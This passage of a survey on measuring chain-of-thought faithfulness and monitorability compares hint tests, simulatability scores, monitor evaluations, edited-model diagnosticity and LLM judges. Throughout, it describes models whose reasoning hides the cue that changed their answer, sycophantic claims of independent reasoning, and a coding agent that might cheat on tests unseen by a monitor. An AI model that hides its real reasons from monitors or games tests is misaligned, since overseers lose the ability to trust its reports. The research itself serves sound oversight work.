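However, the test covers only planted causes, so a model that acknowledges 90% of hints may still give wrong reasons for its answers to ordinary questions. The rate also excludes cases where a hint had no effect. A model that comments on everything odd in its prompt could therefore score well without distinguishing the hints that changed its answer from those that didn't. Siegel and colleagues found this weakness in the original insertion test.

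The test also needs models that fall for hints, and such failures become rarer as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable evaluation dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. In Young's results, however, hints still changed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers, depending on the model.

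### The insertion test on current language models

Researchers still use the original insertion test, mostly on explanations written after the answer. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, ran it on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o made 20 versions of each input, each with one added adjective or adverb. When an addition changed the answer, the explanation did not mention the added word 54.81% of the time on average.

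They then had the models revise their explanations. The most effective feedback was a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer, according to the model's attention weights. Averaged over the four models, the unfaithful shares were as follows:

| Dataset | First explanation | After three revisions |
|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 70.7% | 50.5% |
| ECQA | 47.8% | 29.9% |
| e-SNLI | 46.0% | 27.7% |
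| All three | 54.8% | 36.0% |

Asking the model to name the important words worked nearly as well (37.2%) as using attention. Free-form self-criticism helped less (47.6%), although it produced much longer explanations.

The metric would reward part of this improvement even if the explanations were no more faithful. The inputs are one or two short sentences, so five words are a large share of the text. The test checks only whether one word from the input appears in the explanation, with no penalty for mentioning words that had no influence. A score with such a penalty, such as the phi-CCT, would show how much of the gain comes from better reporting. Wang and Atanasova also leave open whether the method would work for chain of thought.

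### Predicting answers to other questions

A chain of thought normally ends by stating its answer, so an observer can name the answer without learning anything about the model. This is label leakage in nearly every example, and LAS can't adjust for it because too few non-leaking explanations remain to average. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided the problem by asking the observer about different questions, which they call counterfactuals. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it lets people infer how the model will answer them:

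1. The model answers a question and explains its answer, either before or after giving it.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation seems to bear on, ten for each explanation on StrategyQA.
3. An observer decides which answer the explanation implies for each new question. If it implies none, the evaluator drops the question.
4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the evaluator compares its answers with the observer's.

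Two scores follow:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to four new questions and the model gives three of those answers, precision is 0.75. Generality is higher when an explanation covers more varied cases. For instance, "Humans do not eat meat" applies to more kinds of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

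In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but when asked, GPT-4 said pork belly would not be hard to find.

Observers disagreed about which other questions an explanation applies to. For example, if a model says that monkeys do not outlive humans and compares their lifespans, observers might disagree about whether this implies an answer about turtles and sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told observers to judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer, using common sense to fill gaps but following the explanation wherever it applied. Even so, agreement between people was only moderate on StrategyQA and fair on the other task, which was to pick which of two replies people preferred.

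On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, chains of thought had a precision of 77.3% for GPT-3.5 and 81.1% for GPT-4. Explanations written after the answer did about as well, at 76.8% and 83.9%, so writing the reasoning before the answer did not give the expected advantage. Precision was also almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012, against 0.388 between the raters themselves). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case for testing the two properties separately.

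However, precision has no baseline, so it also counts answers that an observer could have predicted without the explanation. One of the paper's checks partly addresses this problem. When the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the observers were clearly using the explanations. The check does not show how high precision would have been without them.

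### Do explanations help with newer models?

Mayne and colleagues add the missing baseline. Their observers are language models that see the original question and the model's answer to it, then predict its answer to a related question with and without the explanation. The score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

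If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. To keep the related questions realistic and close to the case explained, they are drawn from real records, such as those of patients or bank customers, and differ from the original in at most two features. Observers need outside knowledge to predict answers to more distant questions. For example, a model's comparison of the weights of a hummingbird and a pea doesn't show what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

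Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The conclusion was the same when observers read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. But between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one self-driving car dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the evaluators swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, sparing the women.

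Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The researchers see this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But observers still got about nine tenths of the benefit from another model's explanation. Most of the gain therefore shows that models decide in ways other models can describe, which is weaker than showing that models report their own reasoning.

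Other recent results are mixed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested human and model observers before and after they saw an explanation, and Mayne and colleagues describe the findings as positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) covers unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where explanations from two Qwen models gave none of five observers any advantage over the transcript alone. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker observers but hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models confidently stated specific conditions that were often wrong. The positive results may therefore depend on tasks with a few named features and two possible answers.

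### From predicting answers to detecting behaviour

Monitorability is the extent to which a reader of a model's reasoning can detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as whether a user's opinion swayed its answer. The reader, called a monitor, is usually another language model. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of evaluation, following Guan and colleagues. An intervention evaluation plants a cue and tests whether the monitor can detect the cue's influence on the model. In a process evaluation, the monitor looks for evidence of a valid solution when the answer is correct. An outcome-property evaluation tests whether the monitor can detect behaviour that evaluators have labelled independently, such as cheating on an impossible coding task.

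Like simulatability, monitorability measures how well a reader infers something about a model, so it depends on the reader. A monitor, however, only has to detect one property, which the evaluator chooses in advance. Leakage, where an explanation gives away the model's answer, spoils a simulatability test, but a monitor needs reasoning such as "the user wants a yes, so I'll say yes."

The intervention evaluation is close to a hint test in which false alarms count. *OwlSight* (2026) gives its score as:

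caused share = [P(hinted answer with hint) − P(hinted answer without hint)] / P(hinted answer with hint)

adjusted detection rate = flagged share of hinted answers / caused share, up to a maximum of 1

score = adjusted detection rate × √(correctly unflagged share without the hint × correctly unflagged share with it)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint and 50% with it. The share of hinted answers caused by the hint is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, its adjusted detection rate is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If it correctly leaves 100% of responses unflagged without the hint and 81% with it, its overall score is 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68. A monitor that flagged 80% of all responses at random would have an adjusted detection rate of 1 but an overall score of only 0.2.

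In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in the same models. They trained three reasoning models to write shorter chains of thought, and NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. The drop correlated more strongly with how inconsistent the models' answers had become (rank correlation 0.87) than with how much shorter their reasoning was (0.46).

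In a diabetes task, for example, one model's answers originally followed patients' glucose levels almost without exception, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training, the reasoning still named glucose, but the answers no longer followed it reliably, and NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The score fell because the model's behaviour changed, not its explanation, though a reader who trusted the explanation would have been misled.

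Monitorability held up better. When the cue was a user's preference, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. When the cue was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim about what most colleagues believe, scores usually fell by 0.1 or less, but under the tightest length limit they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Some of the shortened reasoning omitted the remark. In one model, the share of cued answers whose reasoning mentioned the remark but presented it as confirming a clinical argument rose from 11% to 37%. A hint test that counted any mention of the remark would pass that reasoning, although the monitor could not detect that the remark had decided the answer.

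### Can monitorability replace faithfulness?

AI oversight researchers disagree about whether to aim for faithfulness or monitorability. According to Li and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue that monitorability is what matters when a monitor checks a model in use, and Korbak and colleagues treat faithfulness tests as proxies for it. Young adds that Baker and colleagues think reasoning can be informative without matching the model's computation. Aiming for monitorability has a practical advantage, because an evaluator can check a monitor's verdict on known cases, while nobody can observe the full process that a faithful explanation would have to reflect.

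The objection is that reasoning can reveal what a model will do and still hide why. A monitor might learn from a coding agent's reasoning that it is about to edit a test file, without learning whether it means to fix the test or cheat. The evaluator could add cheating to the list of properties, but would have to think of it first. Monitorability can substitute for faithfulness when the evaluator knows which behaviour to look for, but works much less well when the aim is to discover the model's reasons.

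Li and colleagues argue that evidence for either property does not establish the other, and they give an example each way. In the first, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws, and three OpenAI models graded its analyses using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. Their combined grade was exactly right 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. Disabling an internal direction linked to identifying a vulnerability changed DeepSeek-14B's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while disabling random directions changed it in 5 to 11. Li and colleagues count this as causal evidence relevant to faithfulness.

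The evidence for that half of the argument is weak. The difference from random directions was borderline (p = 0.051), and it does not show that the written reasoning was faithful. The jury also had to judge whether an analysis was correct, which is harder than noticing a behaviour.

A monitor correctly classified all 22 answers in a balanced set by whether an authority hint had changed them. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, because the changed answers were the ones the hint suggested. The monitor's success therefore gave no evidence about the reasoning. A monitor needs a baseline without access to the chain of thought, just as a simulatability score needs an observer without the explanation.

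Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links in such an argument they have tested and which they have assumed. Under their rules, a university could use the hint study to justify flagging swayed answers with the monitor in similar cases, but not to justify showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

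## Checking chain-of-thought metrics against known cases and against each other

Evaluators can score a chain of thought with more than a dozen tests, but they can't check the scores against the chain's true faithfulness. Chan and colleagues faced the same problem with explanations that highlight words, so they measured each metric's diagnosticity, which is how often it rates a real explanation as more faithful than random word scores. This doesn't work for written reasoning, because a metric might give a random string of words a low score just for being gibberish.

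### Editing a fact so that one explanation becomes right

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create known cases by editing a fact that a model relies on. Suppose they edit one copy of a model so that Rihanna is a researcher, and another so that she is a lawyer. Both copies will deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons. "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is the right explanation for the first copy and the wrong one for the second. To test a metric, they use it to score this explanation and the lawyer one on the same copy, and check whether the right one scores higher.

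causal diagnosticity = (pairs in which the right explanation scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Random scores would give 0.5. The four tasks all keep the answer fixed while changing the reason for it:

- Fact-checking: yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy: the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to _". In one copy Paris is the capital of France, and in the other it is only a French city. Both copies should answer "France".
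- Object counting: the model counts the fruit in "apple, dog, grape". After the edit, the dog is a fruit and the apple an animal, so the answer is still two.
- Multi-hop reasoning: 200 questions from StrategyQA, such as whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood. Eastwood has seven, and Baldwin has three or four depending on the copy.

In the main experiments, the edit is a sentence in the prompt that states the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava also wrote the explanations to fit the edits, because the models' own explanations often left out the edited fact. They tested simulatability, CC-SHAP and the four tests of Lanham and colleagues. Their filler-token test measures how far the answer's probability falls when dots replace the reasoning. Each cell gives the result for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B, to two decimal places.

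| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
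| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Filler tokens were the most reliable metric overall, and the only one significantly better than chance on every task with both models.

### Why the filler-token test did well

One variant of the test replaces the whole explanation with a single "...". If both explanations in a pair lead to the same answer, the test subtracts the same probability from each, the answer's probability after the dots, so the explanation that leaves the model more confident in the answer always scores higher. This variant did even better, reaching 0.948 on fact-checking with Qwen.

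The prompt contains the edited fact, and the wrong explanation contradicts it. A model is probably more confident in its answer when the preceding text agrees with the prompt, so the test may be rewarding consistency with the prompt. An ordinary chain of thought usually has no such contradiction for an evaluator to rely on.

The advantage of filler tokens also disappeared under other conditions. With explanations that Qwen wrote itself, the filler-token test scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and paraphrasing did best. When Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights instead of the prompt, filler tokens scored about 0.50 on fact-checking and object counting and 0.768 on analogies. The score also varied with model size. On analogies, it fell from 0.934 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.218 with a 72-billion-parameter one, while on object counting it rose from 0.663 to 0.903.

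### Continuous scores and ties

Zaman and Srivastava also compared continuous scores, which measure the change in probability, with yes/no scores, which record only whether the answer changed. For filler tokens on fact-checking with Qwen, the continuous version scored 0.828 and the yes/no version scored 0.500. Continuous scores did better in most comparisons, but for paraphrasing they did worse on three of the four tasks.

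The yes/no version did badly because nearly every pair tied. Replacing the reasoning with dots almost never changed the answer, so the right and wrong explanations got the same result. An earlier version of Zaman and Srivastava's study gave no credit for ties, and the same yes/no test scored 0.008 there. The two scores together imply that about 98% of pairs tied.

The earlier version also reached a different conclusion, that the metrics often failed to beat chance and that paraphrasing was the most reliable. Counting ties as half explains only part of the difference. With Gemma on fact-checking, the filler-token score rose from 0.280 to 0.893 between versions. Even if every pair that didn't count in its favour had been a tie, half credit would have raised the score only to 0.64.

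The rest may come from how the two versions treated a rise in probability. The published version counts only a fall as evidence of faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava note that counting rises too changes the results significantly. Which metric came out best therefore depended on scoring rules that a reader could easily overlook.

### What edited models cannot show

The method assumes that the edit worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the right explanation was the more probable one under the edited model. It was nearly always more probable on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. They call the analogy results unreliable. Editing the weights worked better for analogies and object counting but much worse for fact-checking.

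Edited models also make the evaluator's job easier than usual, because the wrong explanation always conflicts with a fact the model has been given. A more worrying explanation would cite true facts that the model didn't use, for instance by saying that Rihanna can't be a researcher because she has sold so many albums. A metric that detects a false occupation may miss this kind of explanation.

The test can't evaluate the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, because the evaluator supplies the explanations and the insertion test needs the model to write a new one after each edit. It also can't evaluate scores defined only for a whole dataset, such as the phi-CCT.

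### Chains that fail one test and pass another

Metrics that haven't been checked against known cases can still be compared with each other, and they often disagree. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, scored six versions of Gemma 2 on CoS-E. The largest chat model had the best score of the six on the insertion test (59) and the worst on CC-SHAP (15).

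Zaman and Srivastava looked for such disagreements in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They gave three small models questions with one of three hints: a professor's opinion, a metadata tag, or black squares marking an option. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not acknowledge it at least 80% of the time in every setting. They then ran the filler-token test and the unlearning test, FUR, on the chains that did not acknowledge the hint.

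Many of these chains passed the filler-token test or FUR. In the filler-token test, up to 60% of Llama 3.2 3B's failed chains affected the answer. FUR found one or more influential steps in at least half of the same model's chains that it could assess. Gemma 3 4B's chains passed the filler-token test more often and FUR less often. In a smaller experiment with larger models, up to 72% of chains passed the filler-token test under the black-squares hint. Almost none passed under the metadata hint, except with one model on one dataset.

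Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the unacknowledged hint affected the answer through the reasoning:

indirect effect = average of [p(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − p(hinted answer | plain question, original reasoning)]

For the professor hint, this was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. They conclude that a chain can omit the hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer, and that what is labeled unfaithfulness in hint tests is often incompleteness.

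A defender of hint tests could accept all of this. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a persuasive argument for C that never mentions the professor. The argument would raise the probability of C even without the hint, so it would show an indirect effect and might pass the filler-token test. But a reader would still not learn why the model argued for C. The filler-token test checks whether the reasoning mattered to the answer, while the hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions a known cause. Every explanation leaves something out, but it should not leave out the cause that changed the answer.

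The defender could also question the evidence that longer or repeated reasoning would reveal the hint. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would acknowledge the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, this was close to 0.9 at k = 16. But if each chain had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the result would be about the same (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Zaman and Srivastava argue that a steady rise with k counts against the view that the model is only occasionally faithful. But the measure can't fall as k grows, so a rise is weak evidence. A person overseeing a model in use also usually reads only one chain.

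The language model used to judge whether each chain acknowledged the hint was also a problem. It matched human labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. If these figures come from the same sample, only about 16% of the chains acknowledged the hint, and a judge that always output "no" would have matched the human labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's findings didn't change when they repeated the comparison using only chains without any hint words, but the 80% failure rate is less certain.

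### The same reasoning under different classifiers

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the 10,276 chains from the earlier 12-model study in which a hint had changed the answer, using three methods. A keyword search with 38 patterns found that 74.4% of chains acknowledged the hint. When a panel of three language models also judged the chains the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for reliance on the hint, not just a mention, and found it in 69.7%. The keyword figure is uncertain because the paper's own rates by hint type imply about 82%.

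The disagreement was much larger for some hints. The table compares the search and panel with Claude Sonnet 4. Cohen's κ measures their agreement on individual cases, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Hint | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
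| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For the sycophancy hint, the panel judged 883 chains faithful that Sonnet judged unfaithful, and the reverse happened only twice. A typical case would be a model that writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and reports that it also arrived at B. The panel accepts the mention as enough, while Sonnet judges the chain unfaithful because it treats the professor's suggestion as incidental.

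Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems better for explaining the answer. The model had answered differently before the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful.

Classifiers with similar overall rates can also disagree on many individual chains. The two classifiers' rates for grader hacking differed by only 2.9 points, but they gave opposite verdicts on 19% of the chains, and most of these differences cancelled out. The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Young had no human labels for these chains, so he could not determine which classifier was most accurate.

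### Language models that grade reasoning

Evaluators increasingly ask language models to grade a chain of thought as a whole. This looks much like the old plausibility test, with a model in place of the human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies, because a judge given only the text can't determine how another model reached its answer.

The judge may also favor persuasive chains if its training resembles that of the model that wrote them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the persuasiveness of language models' explanations to training on large amounts of human writing and on human feedback.

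In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested what such judges can detect. They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful, and had a language model replace one step near the middle with a plausible but illogical one. They showed judges either the altered step with the steps before it or the whole solution. The table gives the share of altered cases that each judge flagged, then the share of correct cases it flagged.

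| Judge | One step | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% / 11.4% | 89.3% / 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% / 29.6% | 88.4% / 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% / 10.4% | 94.2% / 40.4% |

The judges were much less useful on whole solutions, because they also flagged many correct ones. If 10% of a set of solutions contained an error, only about 21% of o4-mini's flags would be right. When an error was present, o4-mini identified the exact step 68.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 55.8% of the time.

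The judges also scored incomplete reasoning too highly. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which had access to the deleted steps, so this part of the test relies on one of the judges being tested.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark wouldn't show that a judge can detect unfaithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Mittal and Arike measure whether each step follows from the previous ones and whether important steps are missing. A model that guesses an answer and then writes a valid proof would pass, but a model that makes an arithmetic mistake, relies on it and reports it accurately would fail, although its written reasoning is faithful.

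Yeo and colleagues provide some evidence that plausible explanations also tend to be faithful. Their metric, Causal Faithfulness, uses activation patching, a way of finding which internal states matter to an output:

1. Run the model on the original input, and on a version with a few words replaced so that the answer changes.
2. Copy one internal state from the original run into the altered run, and record how much of the original output's probability returns.
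3. Repeat this for every word position and layer, once for the answer and once for the explanation.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the two sets of results.

The score is high when the same internal states matter for the answer and the explanation. GPT-4o also rated how plausible the explanations were. Across the six Gemma models, the two scores were positively correlated, more strongly on ComVE than on e-SNLI.

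Yeo and colleagues urge caution about the correlation because the sample is small. Larger models and chat models tended to do better on both measures, so general ability could explain it. The correlation is also across models, so it doesn't show that the more plausible of two explanations from one model is the more faithful. One rating question asked GPT-4o whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o couldn't observe. Jacovi and Goldberg told evaluators not to ask for this kind of judgement.

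Language models can still help with narrower tasks, such as checking whether an explanation mentions an edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* restates the 2020 rule by calling for systematic intervention instead of subjective assessment. Using a model only to check for mentions is compatible with that rule, because the experiment establishes what changed the answer. People can check a sample of the model's judgments, though Young's results show that even checking for a mention needs a precise definition.

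### What to report with a faithfulness score

These failures suggest what a reader needs to know before relying on a faithfulness score:

- What the test would count as a failure. The hint test and the filler-token test gave opposite verdicts on many of the same chains because they measure disclosure and influence.
- The exact change to the text. Replacing the reasoning with one set of dots instead of a long row raised Qwen's diagnosticity on analogies from 0.561 to 0.786.
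- Whether the score records a changed answer or a change in probability, and how it treats ties and rises. These choices helped reverse the ranking of metrics between two versions of one study.
- How often the intervention worked, and what happens to the other cases. Yeo and colleagues' version of the insertion test counted an explanation as faithful if no insertion changed the answer, which happened for 10% to 70% of examples with chat models.
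- A control that should score badly. Unlearning irrelevant text still produced substantial FUR scores in the study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues.
- The judge's full prompt, and its precision, recall and false alarms on cases that people have labelled. An 80% agreement rate concealed a judge that missed more than two thirds of the acknowledgements.
- Results from at least two classifiers. The rate for the sycophancy hint was 97.3% or 53.9% depending on the classifier.
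- The number of chains per question, and whether the score is an average or the best of several. A 13% acknowledgement rate can look like 89%.
- The model and task on which the metric passed a test with known answers. Filler tokens did well on analogies with a small Qwen model and much worse than chance with a large one.
- Whether developers trained the model on the metric. Hsia and colleagues inflated comprehensiveness without changing the predictions or the highlighted words.
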